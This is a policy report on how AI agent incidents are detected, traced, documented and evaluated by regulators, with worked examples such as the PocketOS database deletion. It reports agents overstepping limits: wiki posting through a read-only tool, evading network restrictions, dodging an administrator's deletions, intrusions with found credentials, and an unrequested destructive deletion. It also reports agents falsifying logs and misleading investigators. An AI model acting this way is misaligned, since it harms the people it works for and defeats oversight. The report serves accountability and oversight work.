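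Employees of a developer may know of an incident long before anyone outside, as probably happened with the German wiki described below. Agents might one day report each other, and Chan and colleagues include them among the possible users of an incident reporting system. An agent that deals with thousands of others could notice patterns that no person would, but its reports might be unreliable. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators.

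### Posts on a German wiki

Outside researchers discovered, without help from the developer, that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on public wikis over roughly six weeks in May and June 2026. Most of the posts were on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the events from that wiki's public edit history and published their findings at collusion.wiki.

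The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions. They had plenty of time for the first question, but sometimes only about a minute for each of the others. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write using their reading tool. At first they posted useful links. From 16 June they messaged each other in large numbers, and in the following week they made around 13,000 edits. Many had the same questions, so they could copy each other's answers. They also shared ways to get around their restrictions. One posted a trick for evading OpenAI's network limits, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. Agents that behave like this seem unlikely to report each other.

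An administrator at the wiki had noticed and was deleting the pages in alphabetical order, and an agent responded by making a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The administrator could easily have taken this activity for spam, much as happened with the tip in Philadelphia.

The researchers had several clues about who was running the agents. Many agents had names like "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone could have typed those. Of about 17,000 edits on the main wiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, requests for the same page usually arrived from addresses that OpenAI lists as belonging to its page-fetching tool. From 21 June, people also visited the pages from addresses registered to OpenAI, and a day later the agents abruptly stopped. Together these clues are strong evidence that the agents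 were OpenAI's, and fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was running them internally. The researchers could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing.

If the outside researchers have identified the visitors correctly, OpenAI staff knew about the posts at least two months before the researchers published. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack did not explicitly mention the wiki. The researchers believe a separate group of agents carried out that attack, so the omission may be innocent, but no outsider could have learned of the wiki from the report.

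The discovery also owed a lot to luck. This wiki saves most edits permanently and publishes its visitors' addresses. Some of the other sites the agents used kept less, so some pages are lost. The researchers also had no access to the agents' reasoning traces, from which they could probably have learned more about why the agents did it.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

If a dental supplier receives forty orders overnight from an agent it does not recognise, it has to find out who was running the agent before it can complain to the right company.

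An agent identifier would be the easiest thing to check. Chan and colleagues describe it as a container for information about one instance of an agent, which could include a link to the person or company responsible for it. They compare this link to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. But an identifier doesn't help the supplier if its website cannot recognise it, and someone can strip identifying data from a message along the way. Identifiers also work best for agents that behave as their operators planned, and an agent that has escaped from a test might not present one.

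Credentials are the accounts, passwords and access tokens that an agent uses. If the orders came through a customer account, the supplier can look up the customer. TechRadar's writer recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential, which would also help the practice tell the agent's orders from the manager's. But an account may lead only to a pseudonym. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 signed up with a free email provider and used that address to register with the public registry so that it could publish a malicious software package.

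When an agent uses stolen credentials, login records can implicate the wrong person. Gemini entered two of the three companies with login details it had found in a public repository. An investigator who had only those companies' login records might have first suspected one of their employees.

Network records show which internet address a request came from, and a public registry shows which organisation holds that address. The wiki researchers recognised visitors from OpenAI this way. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address often identifies only the cloud company. That company should know which customer was using the machine, but it has little reason to tell a small supplier. A regulator with the power to demand information could ask on the supplier's behalf, provided the supplier complains before anyone deletes the records.

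### Agents that no developer is watching

Anthropic could search its transcripts because Claude had been running in tests whose records it could obtain. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine. The developer receives no record of what the model does there, so it would have no transcripts to search if the agent broke into a company.

Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. About half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and adapt its strategy as it spread. This was a research demonstration,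 but model companies would be unable to see a real attack of this kind because the models run locally.

They conclude that reporting should cover the whole supply chain of a deployment. For a dental practice whose agent runs on a downloaded model, that might include the company that packaged the model as a product, the suppliers of the agent's tools and the practice itself. They also want the rules to account for an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it works, because a threshold based on the computing power used in training is a poor measure of any of them.

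The proposal would bring in reports from ordinary businesses, which New York's law does not cover. A small practice may not keep good records, so Matias and Zhang also call for systems that make reporting easier. A criminal who runs a model at home will not report anything, whatever the law requires, so a regulator depends on victims, security companies and perhaps the cloud services through which the attack passes.

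### Where a report can go

A victim in the United States can report to several bodies, none of which is the obvious first choice. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. TechRadar's writer advises victims to go to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as well as the police, any reporting body for their industry and the platforms that the agent misused. That may suit a company with a security department, but a dental supplier that has received forty strange orders needs something as simple as the single form on NHTSA's website for reporting a faulty car.

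Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the federal process for developers, according to Hoefer. On 9 October 2026, officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That day, Anthropic reported a group of incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's task force on advanced AI.

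The October guidance from NIST and two security agencies created a separate route for sharing control incidents and near misses with those agencies. Hoefer explains that the task force considers a broader range of incidents, including people breaking into models or tricking them. A developer may therefore have to classify an incident before it knows where to report it. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

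Governments may also need to warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two governments can share only the incidents they know about, so this channel also depends on someone detecting them.

### Public databases and what they count

Public databases collect incidents that are already public knowledge. The OECD's monitor groups news stories about the same event into one entry. Its page on Claude's intrusions, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a disclaimer that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. Such an entry can help a regulator find similar cases, but it is a poor substitute for a first-hand report.

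The number of incidents in a database depends heavily on its rules for what to include. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to the technology news site ITWeb. The same article mentions 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry, which covers roughly the same years, has 487 records.

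Kumar and colleagues built the registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487. Every record needs a working source and a quotation that supports it. One person assigned or settled the labels and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first person's choices, so the check does not measure how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

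The registry separates realised harm, which happened, from demonstrated harm, which someone showed to be possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant in public use, leak data. This counts as demonstrated harm because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
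|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage depends on what gets published, so it can't show how often agents' failures cause harm or what proportion of agents cause harm. If security researchers published another 200 vulnerabilities, it would fall sharply without any agent becoming safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share is 24%, but leaving out one prolific research website raises it to 31%.

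Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but the registry's figures cannot show it, because the records about assistants and autonomous systems come from different mixes of sources. Among those 336 records, realised harm appears in 8% of the 83 about simple assistants and 54% of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. However, 76 of the assistant records came from disclosed vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which almost never involve realised harm, compared with 26 of the records about fully autonomous systems.

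The registry alone cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because it has no measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks that agents ran. It also records each event once, however many people were affected, so a fault that made agents at 1,000 dental practices overpay could count the same as one mistaken purchase. News reports seldom cover safeguards that worked. NASA likewise cautions that the reports its voluntary aviation reporting system has collected for decades cannot show how often something happens.

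A regulator can still use the registry to find out which kinds of failure to look for. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's database during normal use.

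## Writing the report and preserving the evidence

An investigator can learn from a public database that an agent deleted a customer's data, but can seldom find out what the agent had read beforehand, whose permissions it used or whether anyone approved the deletion. Those details are in private logs. The people who report an incident have to decide which details to send immediately and which to keep in case someone asks for them.

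### Three kinds of cause

Aviation investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from an airline's practices down to a pilot's mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents and look for three kinds of causes.

*System factors*, which include the agent's training, system prompt and scaffold, stay the same wherever the agent works, so a fault in one can affect every customer at once. In May 2025, xAI's public chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt.

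*Contextual factors* are the task, tools and available information in a particular use of the agent. Suppose a customer support agent looks up each caller's past orders before recommending anything. On a busy day, the order system limits requests, so the lookups fail and the agent gives generic advice, even though the model hasn't changed.

*Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in how an agent handles its inputs. They can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to understand that a subscription must bill the customer every month. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify mistakes and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

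A cognitive error usually comes last in the chain, and the other factors help explain it. Suppose the dental practice's agent orders forty cases of gloves because it mistook boxes for cases. The supplier's page may have used both units, and the scaffold may have cut off the column heading that distinguished them. The supplier could fix the first problem and the developer the second, but an investigator who recorded only "the agent misread the page" would miss both. Some causes fit more than one category, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever points to a useful correction.

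### The information that tests them

Investigators need three kinds of information to test these possible causes. *Activity logs* record what the model and each part of the scaffold did. With *system documentation and access*, investigators can see how the developer built the agent and what has changed since, and in serious cases can run the same version again. *Tool information* covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and what it returned.

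Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps can help identify all three kinds of cause, while the other items have narrower uses. For example, a change log mainly helps identify system factors, and a tool's error messages mainly help identify contextual factors.

Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak email attack on the publicly available Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the case shows how little an outsider can establish without this material. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for its user's request or had recognised that the text did not come from the user and complied anyway. Those two errors might need different fixes. To determine which occurred, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log.

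### What to send and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues propose that the first report include the exact versions, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted part of the activity log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records for investigators. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain. They add the agent's memory, the chain of people and agents who passed on the task, and the freedom the agent had both by design and in practice. The table combines the main items from both lists.

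| Evidence | Use | Sensitivity | Lost without it | First report or kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, scaffold and tool versions | Grouping incidents from one product; replay | Low | Whether other customers have the same fault | First report |
| System prompt | Comparing actions with standing instructions | Often a business secret | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one | Relevant lines in report; full text kept |
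| User's instruction | Showing what the user wanted | May contain personal data | Whether the task was unclear | Redacted in report; full text kept |
| Permissions | Comparing the agent's access with what the task needed | Low, except for passwords and tokens | Whether narrower access would have prevented the harm | Description in report |
| Human approvals | Showing how freely the agent acted | Low | Whether anyone had a chance to stop it | First report |
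| Tool calls and responses | Showing what the agent did and saw | May contain customers' data | Whether the agent decided badly or had bad information | Redacted in report; full record kept |
| Reasoning trace | Suggesting why the agent acted | High | Clues to its reasons beyond its actions | Kept |
| Memory reads and writes | Tracing an error to an earlier task | High | Old mistakes that led to new ones | Kept |
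| Change logs | Finding an update that introduced a fault | Often a business secret | When the fault began | Kept |
| Receiving system's own records | Checking what the developer and deployer say | May contain other customers' data | Independent evidence of what the agent did | Kept by that system's owner |

Pustozerova and colleagues want records to show which access tokens an agent used. A token works like a password, so a report should identify it without reproducing it. They also warn about logs that record only low-level events. For example, if a log gives only the screen position of a click, investigators need a saved copy of the page to see that the click landed on "approve".

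California's form asks for much less than this. A developer could complete it without giving the model's version or describing a single permission.

### A report on a deleted database

PocketOS makes booking software that many small car rental firms run on. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a commercially available coding agent, for ordinary work when the agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the day after the deletion, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, is the receiving system here.

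A first report written on 25 April from Crane's account might have looked like this.

| Field | Known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent deleted the storage volume that held the live database; this took nine seconds | What the agent did in the minutes before |
| Time | Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon | Exact time and time zone |
| Notice | PocketOS alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes | Whether anyone had told Anthropic or Cursor's maker, Anysphere |
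| Harm | Three months of bookings and new accounts missing; rental firms had no record of customers arriving on Saturday | Whether Railway could recover the data; how many firms were affected |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Settings |
| Scaffold | Cursor | Version |
| Instructions | A routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy used for testing; project rules on safety | Exact wording of the task; full system prompt |
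| Permissions | The agent used a Railway token from a file unrelated to its task; PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions | What other tokens the agent could read |
| Tool call | One deletion request to Railway's programming interface (API) | Railway's response; any earlier attempts that failed |
| Approval | Nobody asked for the deletion, and the API required no confirmation | Whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands |
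| Reasoning trace | None published | Whether anyone had saved it |
| Agent's later explanation | It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Whether this was true |
| Receiving system's records | Held by Railway | Contents and deletion date |
| Response | PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payments, calendars and emails | Whether anyone had cancelled the token |

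The third column matters most to the report's readers because it lists the questions to ask and, in several cases, which company to ask. For example, a regulator could have written to Anysphere that weekend asking it to save the session.

Even this limited information came almost entirely from one witness. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, for instance, attributes nearly every detail to Crane, so a regulator who collected ten such articles would still have only his account.

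### How the follow-up differs

Railway soon published its own version, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. A follow-up report would have to change several entries.

The harm turned out to be smaller than first thought, because Railway recovered the database. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. Crane had believed that the deletion also destroyed the recent backups. According to Abdelwahab, it only made them look unavailable on Railway's website, and Railway also keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters. The event is still an incident, because the rental firms spent a Saturday without their records. But the report should change "data lost" to "data unavailable" and give the time of recovery.

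The entry on permissions should include both companies' statements. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access, though he admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. An investigator could settle much of this by looking at the token page as it was on 24 April, if Railway kept a copy.

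The follow-up would also include a new entry for the correction. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API.

Abdelwahab's account doesn't answer the questions about the agent. It omits the reasoning trace, Cursor's version, the task's wording and the approval settings. An investigator could now cite good evidence for listing a powerful token and an API without a safety delay as contextual factors. But the evidence for cognitive errors, such as mistaking live data for test data and deleting a volume instead of asking, would come mainly from what the agent wrote afterwards. The investigator still wouldn't know whether Cursor's own protections failed or PocketOS had switched them off.

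A follow-up should mark what it corrects and keep the earlier wording, so that readers can later tell what each company knew and when. It should also attach dated messages where it can. Crane quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive and then complains that the executive had not responded publicly. The messages themselves would resolve this apparent contradiction.

Without a follow-up, the first account of an incident tends to persist. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The entry's summary is AI-generated. Crane had said that he had waited 30 hours to learn whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

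### How evidence disappears

Logs start to disappear as soon as an incident is over. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes cases in which employees used AI tools without permission. Firewall logs showing connections to AI services are usually the first to disappear. Companies often discover, sometimes after three days of looking, that they never kept the logs they thought they had. If the only evidence is in a computer's memory, anything the user does next may overwrite it.

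Developers delete records too. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing. With a 30-day log, an investigator could see the purchasing agent's excessive order in June but not the stock list it had misread in March.

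The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't say the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation, and that an attacker who plants false information gradually may go unnoticed for more than six months. A May 2026 memorandum, described in Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*, requires US federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. The earlier baseline was twelve months searchable and eighteen in cheaper storage. The intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026 all came from testing or evaluation. Their victims waited up to about four months for notice, so six months of logs would still have covered the intrusions.

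Updates destroy a different kind of evidence, the setup needed to replay an incident. An investigator needs the same model and scaffold in the same environment, but the developer may replace the model or the scaffold within weeks. If someone replayed the PocketOS session now, Railway's API would delay the deletion by 48 hours and the data would survive. Railway was right to fix its API quickly, but saving a copy of the old version first would have taken little effort.

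Replaying an incident may give a different result even when nothing has changed. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. The original log is therefore more useful than the chance of replaying the incident.

### Evidence that misleads

An agent that can write to its own log can also falsify it, as OpenAI's agents did during the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which fields a report contains may design an attack that leaves no trace in them.

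The TechRadar article recommends relying on the receiving system's log, which the agent does not write, and keeping it where the agent cannot access it. This log is the best check available on a developer's account of an incident, but it is incomplete. Railway's API handled the deletion as it would have handled a command from a person or an automated script, so its log may not have shown that an agent sent the command and could not have shown why.

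Logs can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. Computers' clocks differ, and in an event that lasts nine seconds, a small error can reverse the order of two entries. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarises a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that describes other problems, including late data, missing details and over-condensed summaries. The guide treats anything an AI tool produces while analysing logs as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, so an investigator who has an AI-written timeline still needs the log entries behind it.

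An agent writes its explanation of an incident after the event, in response to the question and whatever text is still in its context, so the explanation isn't a record of how it reached the decision. A user who angrily asks which rules it broke will probably get a list of broken rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and he presented the list as a confession.

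Some of the agent's explanation can be tested. The agent said that nobody had asked for a deletion, which PocketOS could check against the user's instructions. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which is harder to check and would need at least the reasoning trace from before the command. Even that trace may not show the agent's real reasons. TechRadar's writer would treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence, which is a little too strict, since a claim can suggest where to look. It's safest to export the session before asking the agent anything, so that the questions and answers stay separate from the original record.

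### What the US guidance asks for

The October 2026 practices tell organisations to preserve whatever they need to investigate a control incident, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits. According to National Law Review, this includes:

- the model's weights, and the intermediate versions saved during training;
- the environments in which the agent ran, with their network logs;
- reasoning traces and tool calls, in time-stamped logs that resist tampering;
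- actions and tool calls that a safeguard rejected.

Incident reports often leave out rejected actions because they did no harm. But these actions can show that an agent tried several routes before one worked, which makes a simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

Under the practices, agents should also not have access to their monitoring or logs, and organisations should have people verify the key facts, with a cross-check by models from a different family. Investigators should check similar agents for the same failure. Organisations should share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident at an affected company. In voluntary reports to government, the agencies want organisations to describe and explain the unsanctioned actions, not merely state that someone's system was compromised.

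This is more demanding than anything in the state laws, but it is voluntary. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying it is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, unlike the one PocketOS used. TechRadar's writer objects that the monitoring practice lists the model, the scaffold, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The PocketOS case supports his objection, because the most useful fact about it concerns a token.

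Participants in the May workshop asked for records of what ordinary security monitoring misses, such as signs of prompt injection or changes in the model's behaviour. They also wanted common report formats and contractual commitments to provide evidence. These commitments may matter most to small deployers, such as dental practices, which could otherwise request evidence but not require it. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI and may update its log-management guidance, which according to Mondaq has had no meaningful update in two decades. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines.

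### Privacy

A full activity log may contain patients' names, passwords, private emails and a company's trade secrets. European data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold, which conflicts with keeping every prompt in case something goes wrong. The workshop's participants recognised this conflict, and National Law Review advises companies to resolve it before an incident occurs.

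Redaction is the simplest way to protect patients' privacy, but it can remove evidence of what caused the incident. The practice could send a regulator the order for forty cases and black out the details of patients whose appointments the agent had read. If the agent took the number forty from a patient's record, that line would be blacked out too, so someone has to keep the unredacted original.

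Access to the evidence can be tiered. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for a public report, an attempt to reproduce the incident, and a court case. Ezell and colleagues propose that in severe cases investigators could examine a model on the developer's premises or through a special interface, so the model never leaves the company.

Pustozerova and colleagues would replace the narrative text in standard reports with broad categories, because a free description can identify people. This would lose a lot of useful detail. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes of the same vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, that a database could easily file under the same harm and the same technical cause. Publishing the categories and giving the narrative only to the regulator seems better than not writing a narrative at all. European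 aviation already requires both reporting and the removal of identifying details.

Reports also create a security risk. An attacker might target a company because it would then have to describe its systems to a regulator. Publishing only totals helps, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a competitor could submit specially written reports and compare them with the published totals to learn about someone else's incident. For most deployers, a careless leak of personal data is probably the greater danger.

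Limiting how long logs are kept reduces all these risks. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer initial periods where harm is more likely, for instance when an agent can buy things with a user's account. The dental practice's agent would qualify for a longer period. An extension works only if someone notices the incident before the first period ends, so 30 days is too short for an agent whose mistakes may take three months to surface. Agreements to store nothing protect privacy best but may make a full investigation impossible, and Ezell and colleagues would restrict who can have them.

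### Cost

Several US agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds hack, so a 2021 directive required agencies to store far more data. The memorandum that replaced it in May 2026 found that keeping vast quantities without clear use "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies", as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026).

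CISA's guide recommends sorting logs by how people will use them. Recent data that staff need for monitoring stays immediately searchable, which is expensive. Older data moves to cheaper storage but can still be retrieved, and evidence that may matter in an inquiry goes where nobody can alter it. An agent's tool calls, approvals and version numbers take up little space and could go straight into protected storage. Screenshots of every page it visited take up far more, so a deployer might keep them for a shorter time unless the agent spent money or deleted something.

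A small business such as a dental practice has few logs to store but nobody to sort them. It would rely on the company that sells its purchasing agent to provide a button that saves a session and prevents its deletion.

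## Making a preliminary evaluation

Once the evidence is secured, a regulator has to decide whether the event deserves an inquiry. Most reports never lead to one. In 2019, NHTSA judged that fewer than half of the complaints it received (32,482 of 75,267) needed a closer look.

A preliminary evaluation of an incident involving an AI agent would be a short inquiry, after which the regulator would close the case, keep monitoring it or open a full investigation. No AI regulator is known to run this full procedure, so the questions, deadlines and criteria below are proposals adapted from road safety practice. An existing agency might be able to use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that a regulator may not need AI-specific powers to act on reports of harm.

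### Five questions

A regulator should first check whether the report is credible. Arnold and Perren (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a framework written for Britain's transport department, point out that false or misleading reports still take work to identify. They also warn against discouraging the public from reporting while the technology is new. For an agent, the quickest check is usually the receiving system's record. If a dental practice says its purchasing agent ordered forty cases of gloves, the supplier can say which account placed the order and when. The regulator only needs good reason to think the event happened and an agent took part.

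It then has to find out which versions and deployers share the fault. NHTSA groups incidents when a similar part failed in a similar way under similar conditions. For agents, that means the same version of the model, scaffold or tool, the same kind of wrong action and similar instructions. Fifteen complaints from fifteen practices suggest a fault in the product, but if they all come from one practice, the cause may be that practice's settings. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo could identify every robotaxi affected by the school bus fault because it owned them all. A developer that hosts its own agent can do the same, but if customers run the software themselves, the developer may not know who still has the old version.

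The regulator should judge how bad the fault could get by the worst loss the agent's permissions allow, not just the loss in the first report. It should also ask whether anyone would notice the fault in time, as NHTSA does, and whether anyone can undo the action. The PocketOS agent's deletion of a live database deserves a higher rating than an order for gloves, because the deletion took nine seconds and a manager has hours to cancel the order. This holds even though the hosting company later recovered the data.

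Investigators need to know whether the fault is still causing harm before there is time for a formal letter. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times when pupils were getting on and off buses, as the school district had requested, and whether it had fixed the software. A regulator could ask an agent's developer the same questions on the first day. If the agent can still do serious harm, containing it comes before the rest of the inquiry.

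Finally, the regulator should look for similar incidents in earlier reports. NHTSA's investigators have had trouble with this, partly because their records were in several databases that could not share information, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis*. National Law Review reported that an earlier audit, from 2015, found that manufacturers sorted their data into 24 broad categories and often filed similar problems under different ones. A regulator for agents could avoid some of these problems by making every report searchable by version, tool and type of action from the start. It could also search the Agent Incident Registry.

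### The first information request

The best model for a first letter to a developer is NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the agency sent to Waymo about the school buses. Its twelve numbered requests cover software versions, complaints, video, internal tests, design changes and the company's view of the cause. For each answer, Waymo had to identify the source of the information and the date it was last gathered.

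NHTSA gave Waymo 48 days to answer its letter. If Waymo needed longer, it had to ask at least five business days before the deadline and still send whatever it had by the original date. The agency wrote the letter almost seven weeks after opening the case, so the answers were due 95 days after it opened. A developer that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then. A request about an agent should therefore set several deadlines, with the earliest for the evidence likely to be lost soonest.

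This is a draft for the company that sells the dental purchasing agent, after complaints about orders that nobody approved.

| Request | Due | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that you have stopped deleting relevant logs, settings and old versions | 2 working days | Keeps the evidence |
| State whether the agent can still place unapproved orders, and what you have done to stop it | 2 working days | Shows whether the harm is continuing |
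| List each version of the model, scaffold, system prompt and purchasing tool in service this year, with dates and the number of practices using it | 10 working days | Shows who shares the fault |
| For each version, give the number of tasks, purchases submitted and purchases completed, and the hours during which agents were able to pay | 10 working days | Measures exposure |
| List every complaint, refund claim, lawsuit and internal alert about unapproved orders, with the version, practice, date, amount and how you learned of it; mark reports of the same event | 10 working days | Gives a count without duplicates |
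| Describe any change this year in how customers report problems | 10 working days | Tests whether reporting has changed |
| Provide the activity log for each event, with patients' details removed | 30 days | Shows what the agent did |
| Describe relevant changes to the product this year and any planned for the next 120 days | 30 days | Dates the fault and warns of lost versions |
| Provide all tests and analyses of the problem, including drafts | 30 days | Shows what the company knew |
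| Give your view of the cause, the worst plausible harm and whether a customer would notice in time | 30 days | Helps to judge severity |

Ezell and colleagues note that an agent may contain several models and that a filter or parsing code can contribute to an incident, so the logs should cover every model and every part of the scaffold. The 120 days come from NHTSA's letter and matter more for agents, because the developer may replace the faulty version before the regulator has finished reading the logs.

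The request to mark duplicates departs from the practice of NHTSA, which told Waymo to count a customer's complaint and a field report about the same crash separately. That is a sensible way to make sure no document goes missing, and investigators can match the reports later using the dates and vehicle numbers elsewhere in the answer. But anyone who calculated a rate from the raw totals would get it wrong.

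The developer may never have heard about orders that practices noticed late and paid for anyway, so the regulator should send a shorter version of the letter to a sample of practices, including some that have not complained. Outsiders may learn little from the replies. In the public copy of Waymo's answer to a similar request in another case, the space for the number of complaints and crashes is blank.

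### Criteria for each outcome

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Close | The event did not happen, or a person caused it without the agent; *or* one deployer's settings caused it and the deployer has corrected them; *or* the worst plausible harm is small and reversible, people notice it in time and the rate is low |
| Keep under watch | The account is credible and the harm limited, but there are too few events to judge; *or* the developer has changed the agent too recently for anyone to tell whether the change worked |
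| Investigate fully | The agent could still cause a death, a serious injury or a large loss that nobody can reverse; *or* the rate has risen and neither better reporting nor a change in the agent's work explains it; *or* incidents continue after a fix; *or* the developer's answers are missing or conflict with other records |

If a case meets the criteria for both closing and full investigation, the regulator should investigate. Otherwise, a developer that gives incomplete answers could get the case closed by reporting only small losses.

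Arnold and Perren suggest something like the middle outcome when they propose that a regulator file less serious reports for a later study of patterns. The danger is that the regulator may forget the cases it is watching. The inspector general's staff examined ten of NHTSA's highest-priority issues and found that their average age was 771 days. Each case under watch should have a review date and a condition for reopening it sooner. For the purchasing agent, the regulator might look again after 90 days, or as soon as three more practices complain or one loses more than £5,000.

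### When one event is enough

A single event should be enough to open a preliminary evaluation if:

- it killed or seriously injured someone, or destroyed something that nobody can restore;
- the agent got past a limit that should have stopped it and reached an outside party;
- so many copies of the agent are doing the same work that similar events have probably gone unnoticed.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the case, relied on the last of these reasons. The agency had one news report and no injuries. But Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. The Austin school district's count of 19 violations soon confirmed this.

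The agency also acted on a single event in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi in public service struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records only minor injuries, but the agency opened a case five days after the crash to examine whether the car had driven cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA explains that it need not wait for serious injuries by citing a 1977 US appeals court ruling that the road-safety law exists to prevent them.

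Most cases start with more than one report, but often not many more. In November 2026, NHTSA opened one evaluation after twelve reports of burns from air bags and another after five reports of child-seat clips that broke into small pieces. A child had put one of the pieces in their mouth. The same month, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of Honda engines that fail to restart, after 701 complaints. These numbers would make poor thresholds for agents, because a dangerous fault in a little-used product may never produce five reports.

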